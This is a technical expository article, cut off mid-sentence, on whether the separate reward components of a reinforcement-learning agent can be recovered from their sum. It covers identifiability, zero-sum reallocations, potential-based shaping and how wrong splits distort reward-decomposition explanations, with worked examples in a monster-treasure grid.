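# Recovering Individual Reward Components from a Summed Reward

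## What does it mean to learn reward components from their sum?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a game character or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in many tasks it is the sum of several parts. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem, the agent has to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The reward for each step adds together a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and several smaller terms that encourage the craft to stay upright and come in slowly. An ordinary learning algorithm receives only the sum. Recovering the parts from the sum is hard because many different sets of parts add up to the same number.

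The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so a small $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for little. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Many algorithms learn an estimate of $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimated value.

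Suppose now that the total reward is the sum of $K$ component rewards, $R = R_1 + \dots + R_K$. For a fixed policy the Q-functions add up in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

The components' Q-functions add up to $Q^\pi$ because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. This holds for any $K$ functions whose sum is $R$, however complicated they are. The Q-functions of a wrong split therefore also add up to $Q^\pi$, so the fact that they add up is no evidence that a split is the true one.

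### Components that the designer supplies

Most work on decomposed rewards starts with known components. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent sends its Q-values for the available actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. The agent as a whole learns a globally optimal policy if each subagent runs Sarsa, which values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there. Its policy is suboptimal if each subagent instead runs Q-learning, which values the next state by the action that is best for that subagent alone.

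The additivity above requires a single policy for all components, which the second rule doesn't guarantee. A component's optimal Q-function assumes that the agent will act only to maximize that component, and no single policy may be able to do this for all $K$ components. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) accepted this mismatch to speed up learning. Their network has one output per component, which learns that component's Q-function by Q-learning. They acknowledge that the sum of these separately optimal functions differs from the optimal Q-function of the total reward. They also tried learning the Q-functions of an agent that moves at random, for which the sum is exact. On a toy task with fruit scattered over a 10×10 grid and one component for each of ten possible fruit locations, their method did best with the random-policy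 target and clearly beat a standard deep Q-network with the same architecture.

Their larger test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward component. The method scored 25,304 points from the usual fixed start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. Part of that margin comes from knowledge built in by hand, including object positions, each object's point value and a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. The object positions alone do not explain the margin, since an earlier algorithm, A3C, scored only 2,423 when it was also given them.

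Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, show how badly learning can go wrong when each component assumes its own future actions. In their small grid of cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, an agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into the wall until the episode ended. The treasure component had sensible values, but the gold component assigned a high value to bumping into the wall. An agent interested only in gold could still go and fetch it from there, whereas stepping onto the treasure ended the episode. When the components were summed, bumping into the wall had the highest total value. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues instead compute the action that maximises the sum and update every component with that one action. They prove that, when the algorithm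 stores a separate value for each state and action, each component then converges to its correct Q-function under the optimal policy.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to actor-critic methods, which train a policy network alongside the Q-function and so can handle continuous actions such as engine thrust. The Q-network has one output per component, each trained on its own component reward, and a weighted sum of the outputs is used to improve the policy. The direct version of this method did noticeably worse than the undecomposed algorithm over eight benchmark environments. Two changes closed the gap, one of which reconciles the conflicting gradients that arise when one network has many outputs to fit. The environments already computed their rewards as sums, so the experimenters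 only had to expose the terms.

These methods all have a separate training target for each component. Van Seijen and colleagues minimise a sum of squared errors, one for each component, so an error in any component adds to the loss whatever the others output.

### Why anyone wants the components

The most obvious reason to learn reward components is to explain an agent's choices. If a racing agent swerves, a single Q-value doesn't show whether it swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions by subtracting their Q-values component by component, which gives a list of reasons for and against the choice. When the list is long, they keep only the smallest set of positive reasons that together outweigh all the negative ones. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) treat this as an established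 technique in which the designer splits the reward into meaningful terms before learning starts. They add that such explanations may help laypeople, but that more work is needed before anyone can act on them.

Debugging is a second use. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two faults in Lunar Lander that a total Q-value would have hidden. First, the predicted value of the landing bonus went flat near the end of the episode when it should have kept changing. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations are constant during the wait, so no network could have predicted the bonus's timing from them. Adding an input that measured the time since the craft stopped moving markedly improved the predictions. Second, the predicted value of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty, and constraining its sign removed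 the error.

Having separate components also lets one change their weights. A robot that has to walk over obstacles is far more likely to fall than to make progress early in training, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that it was learning to stand still because of the penalty for falling. They raised that penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training, and the robot moved forward sooner. Because the component Q-functions do not include the weights, they also give the current policy's value under any other weights. The paper notes that they do not give the value of the policy that retraining with those weights would produce.

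The last reason is faster learning, which was the aim of the Hybrid Reward Architecture. A component that depends on only a few features of the state tends to have a simpler Q-function than the total reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues split one problem with about $10^{77}$ possible inputs into close to 1,800 small ones with about a thousand states each.

### When only the total is visible

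Often nobody can expose the terms. The reward may come from a simulator that returns one number, or from a log that recorded nothing else. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, describe this as the situation in most environments: the reward has a structure, but the agent has access to neither the component functions nor their values. The components then have to come out of a model with $K$ outputs, or heads, $g_1, \dots, g_K$, each meant to represent one component reward. The basic training loss is

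$$\big(r - g_1(s,a) - \dots - g_K(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the observed total. Compared with the loss in the Hybrid Reward Architecture, the sum has moved inside the square. There is now a single error for all the heads together, and if one head is 5 too high while another is 5 too low, the loss is unchanged.

van Seijen and colleagues remark in passing that a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. For them this was a freedom, because the designer could choose a convenient one, preferably one in which each component depends on few state variables. When the aim is to recover the components that actually generated the total, the same fact becomes the main obstacle.

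The missing property is called identifiability. The components are identifiable from a given kind of data if only one split would fit an unlimited, noise-free supply of it. If several splits would fit, the components are not identifiable, though some facts about them may be, and their sum always is wherever the total is observed. The concept comes from statistics and is already used in reward learning, which infers a reward function from evidence such as demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit such evidence equally well even with infinite data, and they call the reward partially identifiable in that case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term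 "feasible set" for the rewards that remain equally plausible. In both works the unknown is a single reward function, whereas here the total is known at every observed step and the feasible set is a set of splits.

Identifiability is a property of the problem, so it can be settled before training anything. It differs from accuracy, which measures how close a particular trained model's predictions are to the truth. A larger network or another million samples will usually bring the predicted total closer to the observed total, but neither rules out any of the splits that fit that total perfectly. So a model can predict the total without error in every state and still have heads that are wrong nearly everywhere the true components are nonzero. Even when the components are identifiable, a model may estimate them poorly because there is too little data or the optimiser got stuck, and then more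 data or better training does help.

### A treasure, a monster and one number

For example, Lin and colleagues use the Monster-Treasure task, in which an agent moves around a grid containing a treasure chest and a wandering monster. The treasure component is 2 when the agent finds the treasure, and the monster component is −2 when the agent collides with the monster. Otherwise each component is 0. The model trains only on the sum of the two components.

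A 5×5 grid keeps the counting easy. Let the agent be in cell $x$, the monster in cell $m$ and the treasure in cell $t$, and let them share cells freely. There are then $25^3 = 15{,}625$ states. Take the reward to depend only on the state, so that the true components are

$$R_{\text{treasure}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x = t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{monster}} = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if } x = m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

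The total is always 2, −2 or 0, and it is 0 either when the agent has met neither object or when it has met both at once.

Lin and colleagues mention two trivial ways to split this total. One gives each head half, and the other gives the first head everything and the second zero. The table shows both splits beside the true components, with the treasure head first in each pair.

| Where the agent is | States | Total | True components | Half and half | Everything in one head |
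|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the treasure only | 600 | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| On the monster only | 600 | −2 | 0, −2 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| On both | 25 | 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| On neither | 14,400 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three splits reproduce the total exactly in all 15,625 states, so the loss above is zero for each, and we can't choose between them from the total alone. Extra terms in the loss can favour one split over another, and Lin and colleagues report that theirs separated the two rewards on this task.

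The model has no separate target for each head. In the 600 states where the agent stands on the treasure alone, for example, the total is 2, and the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (7, −5) fit it equally well. The same problem affects the 25 states in which the two rewards cancel. A person who sees only the total of 0 can't tell these states from the other 14,400 with the same total, but the model can, because its input includes the positions of all three objects.

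Averaged over all states with equal weight, the treasure head's squared error is about 0.083 under the half-and-half split and 0.16 when the first head outputs the whole sum. Both errors look small only because the true components are both zero in 92% of the states. A head that had learned nothing about treasure and output 0 everywhere would also have an error of 0.16.

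## Which splits of a reward fit the same total?

Infinitely many splits fit the Monster-Treasure total, including the half-and-half split and the split that puts everything in one head. To describe them all, suppose that the model observes the total exactly at every step and that each head can output any number for any input. An input is whatever the heads can see, which may be the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state.

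Let $R_1, \dots, R_K$ be the true components and let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be heads that reproduce the total at every input. Write $z_i = g_i - R_i$ for the error of head $i$. Then

$$\sum_i z_i = \sum_i g_i - \sum_i R_i = R - R = 0,$$

so the errors cancel at every input. Conversely, if we take any functions $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that cancel at every input and add them to the true components, the resulting heads still sum to $R$. The splits that fit the total are therefore exactly the sets $R_1 + z_1, \dots, R_K + z_K$ in which the $z_i$ sum to zero. Such a set of functions is a zero-sum reallocation, because it moves reward between heads and leaves the sum alone. In the half-and-half split, for example, the reallocation is −1 for the treasure head and +1 for the monster head wherever the agent stands on the treasure alone.

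The proof does not use the environment's dynamics, the discount factor or the policy that collected the data. It also does not require the $R_i$ to be the true components. They can be any split that fits, so any two fitting splits differ by a zero-sum reallocation.

### How many numbers are free

Each input has $K$ outputs and one equation, so $K-1$ of the outputs are free. With $N$ possible inputs, $(K-1)N$ numbers are free. The 5×5 grid has 15,625 states and two heads that take only the state as input, so there are 31,250 outputs, 15,625 equations and 15,625 free numbers. The treasure head can output any number in each state, as long as the monster head outputs the rest of the total.

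Adding heads or inputs makes this worse. A third head, perhaps for energy use, would double the free numbers to 31,250. With only the original two heads, adding the agent's move (one of four) as an input would give 62,500 free numbers, even though neither true component depends on the move.

More data cannot reduce the number of free values. One visit to each of the 15,625 states gives every equation, and further visits only repeat them. If the environment turns out to have more states, each one adds one equation and $K$ unknowns, so the number of free values rises. In states the agent never visits, the sum is also unconstrained.

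It is easy to see what fills the gap in a model that stores a separate number for each head in each state. The derivative of the squared error $(r - \sum_j g_j)^2$ with respect to $g_i$ is $-2(r - \sum_j g_j)$, which is the same for every $i$. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves all the heads in that state by the same amount, and the differences between them never change. If the heads start at $g_i^0$, they end at

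$$g_i^0 + \frac{1}{K}\Big(R - \sum_j g_j^0\Big).$$

When both heads start at 0, training produces the half-and-half split. If they start at 5 and −5 in a state where the total is 2, they finish at 6 and −4. Training changes only the sum, so the difference between the heads keeps its starting value however long training goes on. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so the differences between its heads do change during training. Those changes come from the architecture and the optimiser, because the observed totals contain no information about the differences.

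### Constant offsets

The simplest reallocation shifts each head by a fixed number $c_i$, with the $c_i$ summing to zero. These shifts account for only $K-1$ of the free numbers, or one in the grid. Statisticians meet the same problem in additive models, which predict an outcome as a sum of functions of separate input variables. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding any constant to one function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged.

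In a task that never ends, adding a constant offset $c_i$ to a component's reward at every step does little harm. It raises every return by $c_i + \gamma c_i + \gamma^2 c_i + \dots = c_i/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of actions stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an offset of 1 adds 10 to every Q-value of that component. The same offset arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a degree of freedom that observing expert policies can never remove.

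Offsets do matter if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose that the grid episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the treasure head is 1 too high everywhere while the monster head is 1 too low. An agent that maximised the treasure head alone would get $2 + 1 = 3$ by stepping onto the treasure at once, but $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ by wandering for ever, so its best policy would be to avoid the treasure. Any offset above $2/9 \approx 0.22$ has this effect.

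### Potential shaping, one component at a time

A much larger family of reallocations leaves each component's ranking of actions intact. It comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

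$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that if you choose any function of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted value at the next state minus its value at the current state to the reward, the set of optimal policies stays the same whatever the transition probabilities. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make the agent's learned policy suboptimal.

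The converse originally allowed for jumps from any state to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under a much weaker condition: whenever two different states can follow a given state, two different actions can lead to them. So knowing that the agent can't teleport, as we usually do in a grid, doesn't by itself make other extra rewards safe.

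To apply shaping to a split, give each head its own potential $\Phi_i$ and let the potentials sum to zero in every state. The added terms then cancel as well, so this is a zero-sum reallocation. Its effect on a component's return follows from writing out the discounted sum of the added terms over the first $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_i(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

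Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with each sign, and drops out. If $\Phi_i$ is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi_i(s_0)$. This is the same for every trajectory that starts in $s_0$, so it is also the average over trajectories under any policy $\pi$. The Q-function of the shaped head is therefore

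$$\tilde{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi_i(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The shift depends on the state but not on the action, so it doesn't change the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as one that receives none but starts from Q-values based on the potential. A shaping error in one component is therefore equivalent to a different initial estimate of that component's values.

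A constant offset in an endless task is the special case where the potential is the same in every state, $\Phi_i = -c_i/(1-\gamma)$. The avoided treasure example can also be described by a potential. When episodes can end, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states so that the term $\gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T)$ vanishes, which rules out a nonzero constant potential.

Multiplying one head by a positive constant can distort the other heads, although this change is also harmless for a single reward. Doubling head 1 adds $R_1$ to it, so the other heads must together decrease by $R_1$ to keep the total the same. Head 1 still ranks the actions correctly, but at least one of the others now contains a penalty for whatever component 1 rewards.

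### An example with two states

Consider an environment with two states, A and B. On each step the agent either stays in its current state or moves to the other. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 2$. Component 1 is 1 for every step that ends in A, and component 2 is always 0. Suppose we shape the heads with the potentials $\Phi_1(A) = 1$, $\Phi_1(B) = 0$ and $\Phi_2 = -\Phi_1$. Moving from A to B adds $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ to head 1 and +1 to head 2. Moving from B to A adds $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = +0.9$ to head 1 and −0.9 to head 2.

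The table gives these terms for all four moves. Its last three columns show the optimal Q-values for head 1, which are the returns from making each move and then maximising head 1. The final column uses a different reallocation, which adds 2 to head 1 and subtracts 2 from head 2 for every move that ends in B.

| Move | Shaping term, head 1 | Shaping term, head 2 | Q-value, true component 1 | Q-value, shaped head 1 | Q-value, head 1 with +2 for moves to B |
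|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.1 | +0.1 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| A to B | −1 | +1 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| B to A | +0.9 | −0.9 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |

Shaping lowers both Q-values in state A by 1 and leaves those in state B unchanged, as the formula predicts. In both states, moving to A is better than moving to B by 1, with or without shaping. An agent that moves back and forth gains nothing from the shaping terms, because the 0.9 it collects on returning to A cancels the discounted loss of 1 the next time it leaves. If head 1 had gained the 0.9 without the matching loss, the agent could have collected it on every round trip. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs in shaping procedures to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

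In the final column the preference is reversed, so the policy that maximises head 1 now goes to B and stays there, which earns nothing from the true component 1. The total has not changed for any move, so an agent trained on the total would still go to A. But explanations built from the heads would be wrong about why it goes there, because head 2 now contains a penalty of 2 for moving to B that no true component has.

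### What the heads have to see

The shaping term contains the next state $s'$, so a head can represent it exactly only if its inputs include or determine $s'$. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine $s'$, so $(s,a)$ is enough input. In the two-state example, the action is the choice of next state, so both heads could be functions of state and action.

If the next state is random, a head that sees only $(s,a)$ can't output $\gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$, but it can output the average of that term over possible next states,

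$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_i(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi_i(s).$$

The expected return is the same as before, so the Q-function still shifts by $-\Phi_i(s)$ under every policy. This does not require the heads to have access to the transition probabilities, because the loss is zero for any values that cancel, including these.

Heads that take $s'$ as input can also split the reward in different ways when transitions are random, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, one can add 3 to head 1 when the first state follows and subtract 3 when the second does, with the opposite changes to head 2. Neither component's Q-function changes.

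*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a theorem about agents that choose actions at random, with probabilities that increase with a softened form of the Q-value. Two reward functions on state-action pairs lead such an agent to the same policy if and only if they differ by an averaged shaping term. Any other reallocation on state-action pairs therefore changes the policy such an agent would learn from at least one of the heads alone. Kang credits the theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar and to later work on inverse reinforcement learning.

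In the grid with four moves, two heads that take state and action as input have 62,500 free numbers once their sum is fixed. Shaping accounts for 15,625 of these, one potential value per state. The other three quarters change how a component ranks actions.

Heads that take only the state as input can still absorb shaping, even though the shaping term depends on where the agent goes next. Kang's exact condition for state-only rewards to rule out shaping, apart from a constant offset, is that no non-constant potential has an averaged shaping term that depends on the state alone. The running example violates this condition if the monster moves independently of the agent, the treasure stays put and the game never ends. Adding 3 to the treasure head whenever the monster is in the top left corner, and subtracting 3 from the monster head in the same states, keeps the total the same. The agent can't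 influence how often the monster is in that corner, so the expected gain is the same for every policy. The treasure head therefore still gives the right policy for collecting treasure, even though it now includes a reward for the monster's position. The same holds for any potential that depends only on the positions of the monster and the treasure, which gives 625 free numbers.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes a second way in which state-only rewards can fail this condition. Suppose two sets of states do not overlap, every move from the first set leads to the second, and the second can only be entered from the first. Adding $c$ to the reward in the first set and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the second then leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A grid coloured like a chessboard is an example if the agent must move to a neighbouring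 cell on every step, because it then alternates between dark and light cells. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one could add 0.9 on dark cells and subtract 1 on light cells, the same numbers as in the two-state example.

In these cases, each head receives the whole state as input. Giving each head only part of the state, for example by leaving the monster out of the treasure head's input, rules out many of these reallocations. A later section covers when it rules out all of them.

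### Choosing a split and recovering the true one

A modeller who wants a single answer can add a rule, called a normalisation, that selects one of the splits that fit. For constant offsets, the usual rule requires every head to average zero over the data and uses a separate constant to account for the average total. The true treasure component is 2 when the agent is on the treasure and 0 everywhere else, so it averages $0.08$ over all 15,625 states with equal weight. Applying the rule to the true split therefore gives a treasure head that outputs 1.92 on the treasure and −0.08 everywhere else.

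The rule's result also depends on which agent collected the data. If the agent stood on the treasure in a tenth of the recorded steps, the average would be 0.2 and the treasure head would output 1.8 and −0.2. Neither version is the true component. Centring also removes only one free number, leaving the other 15,624. Zhang and colleagues caution that authors often say such constraints make a model more interpretable, when the constraints ensure only stable estimates and good predictions.

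Among the splits that fit, choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared outputs removes all the free numbers, because the only such split gives every head $R/K$. With two heads, this is the half-and-half split, which Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, call uninteresting because it contains no information beyond the original reward.

For potential shaping, the normalisation of Jenner and colleagues is particularly clean. They group together all reward functions that differ only by shaping, and they pick one member of each group by a condition borrowed from vector calculus. The divergence of a reward function at a state is

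$$(\operatorname{div} R)(s) = \frac{1}{\nu(s)}\Big(\sum_{\text{moves out of } s} w\,R \;-\; \gamma\sum_{\text{moves into } s} w\,R\Big),$$

where $\nu$ and $w$ are positive weights on states and moves. They prove that each group contains exactly one reward function whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that it is also the member with the smallest weighted sum of squares. The user has to choose the weights, and a different choice of $w$ generally selects a different member.

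In the two-state example, with all weights equal to 1, the true component 1 does not have zero divergence. Its rewards total 1 over the moves out of state A and 2 over the moves in, so its divergence there is $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. The member of its group with zero divergence gives about 0.52 for staying in A, −0.52 for staying in B, 0.03 for moving from B to A and −0.03 for moving from A to B. It ranks actions as the true component does, but its rewards are quite different from the true values of 1, 0, 1 and 0. We can't recover the designer's reward of 1 for moves to A from the normalised reward, because every reward in the group normalises to the same four numbers.

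The head that gained 2 for every move to B now gives 1 for moves to A and 2 for moves to B, which is the constant 2 minus the true component. The same rule removes the constant because it is a shaping term. This leaves the previous answer with every sign reversed, so staying in A gets −0.52 and staying in B gets +0.52. The rule again gives exactly one answer, but this one rewards the opposite of what the true component rewards.

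Applying the rule to every head produces heads that add up to the normalised total, which generally differs from the observed total. One can keep the observed total by normalising $K-1$ of the heads and giving the last one the remainder, but the choice of which head comes last is also arbitrary. The rule remains useful for its original purpose, measuring the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences due to shaping.

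A condition is evidence if it is known to be true, and a normalisation if the analyst only declares it. Kang discusses a condition from economics that fixes the reward of one "anchor" action at zero in every state. If that reward really is zero, the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine all the other rewards. If the analyst only declares it to be zero, the calculation still returns a unique reward, but it may differ from the true reward by shaping. Similarly, setting the treasure head to 0 in some state is a convention unless someone knows that the treasure component is 0 there, in which case the zero is a component label.

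Kang also distinguishes normalisations from restrictions, which limit the preferences that a model can represent. Grimm and Singh's model contains such a restriction, because each head outputs a positive share of the total and the shares add up to one. In the grid, this cuts the free numbers from 15,625 to 1,200, one for each state in which the total is not zero. It also excludes the true components, which are 2 and −2 in the 25 states where the agent meets the treasure and the monster together. The total in those states is 0, so every share of it is also 0.

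## Which uses of the components does the ambiguity affect?

A wrong split does not affect an agent that acts on the total, because every split that fits has the same total. It causes harm only when someone uses a component separately, and the amount of harm depends on the use and on how the heads differ from the true components.

Let $z_i$ again be the error of head $i$. Let $Z_i^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of that error when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Expectations add, so the Q-function of the head is

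$$\tilde{Q}_i^\pi(s,a) = Q_i^\pi(s,a) + Z_i^\pi(s,a).$$

As derived in the previous section, $Z_i^\pi$ is $c_i/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere for a constant offset in an endless task and $-\Phi_i(s)$ for potential shaping, neither of which depends on the action. Conversely, if $Z_i^\pi$ depends only on the state, then the error averaged over next states is $Z_i^\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Z_i^\pi(s')]$, which is a shaping term with potential $-Z_i^\pi$. Any other reallocation therefore shifts a head's Q-values by different amounts for different actions in some state. This holds even if the heads see only the state, because different actions lead to different states.

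Wiewiora showed that a learner with shaped rewards behaves like one with different starting values. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that this holds only if adding the same constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change how the learners choose actions. Likewise, shaping doesn't affect a use of the components if adding such a constant doesn't change the result.

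### Explaining a choice between two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues call their component-by-component comparison of two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, a reward difference explanation:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2).$$

Their interface draws each difference as a bar. Here $Q_i$ is component $i$'s Q-function under the policy that is optimal for the total reward, and that policy is the same for every split that fits.

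If the heads are wrong, each bar is off by $Z_i(s,a_1) - Z_i(s,a_2)$. This difference is zero for constant offsets in endless tasks and for shaping, so neither changes the explanation.

The same is true of their minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two sets of bars. The positive set is the smallest set of positive bars whose total exceeds $d$, the total size of all the negative bars. If $v$ is the total of the positive set without its smallest bar, the negative set is the smallest set of negative bars whose total size exceeds $v$. It shows why the positive set needs all its members. When several sets are equally small, the one with the largest total takes priority.

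Suppose the bars are +5, +3, +1, −4, −1.5 and −0.2. Then $d = 5.7$, so +5 alone is not enough and the positive set is +5 and +3. Without the +3, $v = 5$. It takes both −4 and −1.5 to outweigh this, so they form the negative set. The calculation uses only the bars, so any reallocation that doesn't change them doesn't change the minimal sufficient explanation.

Action-dependent reallocations can change both explanations, and a few spot checks may not reveal it. In the Monster-Treasure grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the episode ends when the agent meets either object, the treasure is in the cell to the agent's right, and a stationary monster is in the cell to its left. The true reasons for stepping right rather than left are +2 for the treasure and +2 for the monster. The half-and-half split gives the same two values, since each head outputs 1 on the treasure and −1 on the monster. Putting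 the whole reward in the treasure head gives +4 and 0.

If a wall replaces the monster on the left and the monster moves to the far end of the grid, bumping into the wall delays the treasure by one step, which reduces its value from 2 to 1.8. The true bars for stepping right are then +0.2 for the treasure and 0 for the monster. The split with everything in one head is wrong and failed the previous check, but it gets these bars right. The half-and-half split, also wrong, passed that check but gives +0.1 and +0.1 here, so a reader would conclude that the monster was half the reason for the move.

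In fact, if the heads see the state and action and nothing else limits them, the total places no limit on the individual bars except their sum. Choose any functions $D_i(s,a)$ that add up to zero over the heads (and are zero once the episode has ended), and set

$$z_i(s,a) = D_i(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[D_i(s',a')].$$

These errors also sum to zero, so the heads still fit the total, and the resulting shift $Z_i^\pi$ equals $D_i$. The choice between the treasure and the wall could therefore appear as +5 for treasure and −4.8 for the monster, or the reverse, with the same training loss.

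A head can have the right optimal policy and still give the wrong bars in a reward difference explanation. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that some extra rewards preserve the optimal policies even though their returns depend on the agent's actions. Every optimal action has to remain optimal and every other action has to remain worse, but the gaps between actions can grow or shrink, and the bars show those gaps.

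When a designer adds shaping with an action-dependent potential $\Phi(s,a)$, the agent can correct for it by adding the potential back to the Q-values before choosing an action, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. The designer knows what to add back because they chose the potential, whereas someone whose heads learned from the summed reward does not know which shift to undo.

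### What people take from the bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies, one with a highway driving simulation and one with Ms. Pac-Man. The studies kept 127 and 159 participants, respectively, after screening out inattentive or very fast respondents. Participants saw selected moments from several agents' behaviour, either with or without bars for the component Q-values. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, they judged which the agent put first, or whether it was indifferent.

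The bars helped in both studies. The effect was clearer in Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001) than on the highway, where p-values for the comparisons with and without bars ranged from 0.014 to 0.018. One of the highway agents received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw the bars correctly identified its priorities 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers selected the moments, compared with 18% or 26% for those who saw only videos. The bars did not make participants more confident or satisfied than the best videos did.

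None of this tests heads that learned from the total, because the researchers wrote the separate rewards themselves and trained one head on each. They used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, in which each head's values are based on its own choice of future actions, so the bars need not match the returns of the agent's actual policy. For Ms. Pac-Man, they determined the agents' true priorities partly from the agents' Q-values. The answer key was therefore not independent of the bars that some participants saw, which may have inflated the measured benefit.

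How participants used the bars matters more for the ambiguity. The Ms. Pac-Man charts showed component values for only the chosen action, so participants could not subtract one action's bars from another's. One participant inferred an agent's priorities from the fact that "Eating ghosts was a minor section on the graph". This inference relies on the size of a Q-value, which shaping changes by $\Phi_i(s)$. The highway charts showed all five actions, but Septon and colleagues' example interprets them by the largest component, not the difference between actions. If the heads were wrong only by shaping, reward difference explanations would be correct, but people who read the charts this way could still misjudge the agent.

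User studies are uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (Saulières, 2026) counts 55 among 238 works. Eight of the ten surveyed works that explain an action by its expected rewards use reward decomposition.

### Changing the weights

Suppose an engineer has trained heads on the total and now wants a more cautious agent. The engineer multiplies head $i$ by a weight $w_i$ and trains a new policy on the weighted sum, which is

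$$\sum_i w_i g_i = \sum_i w_i R_i + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The second sum is zero when all the weights are equal. When the heads differ from the true components by shaping, it becomes

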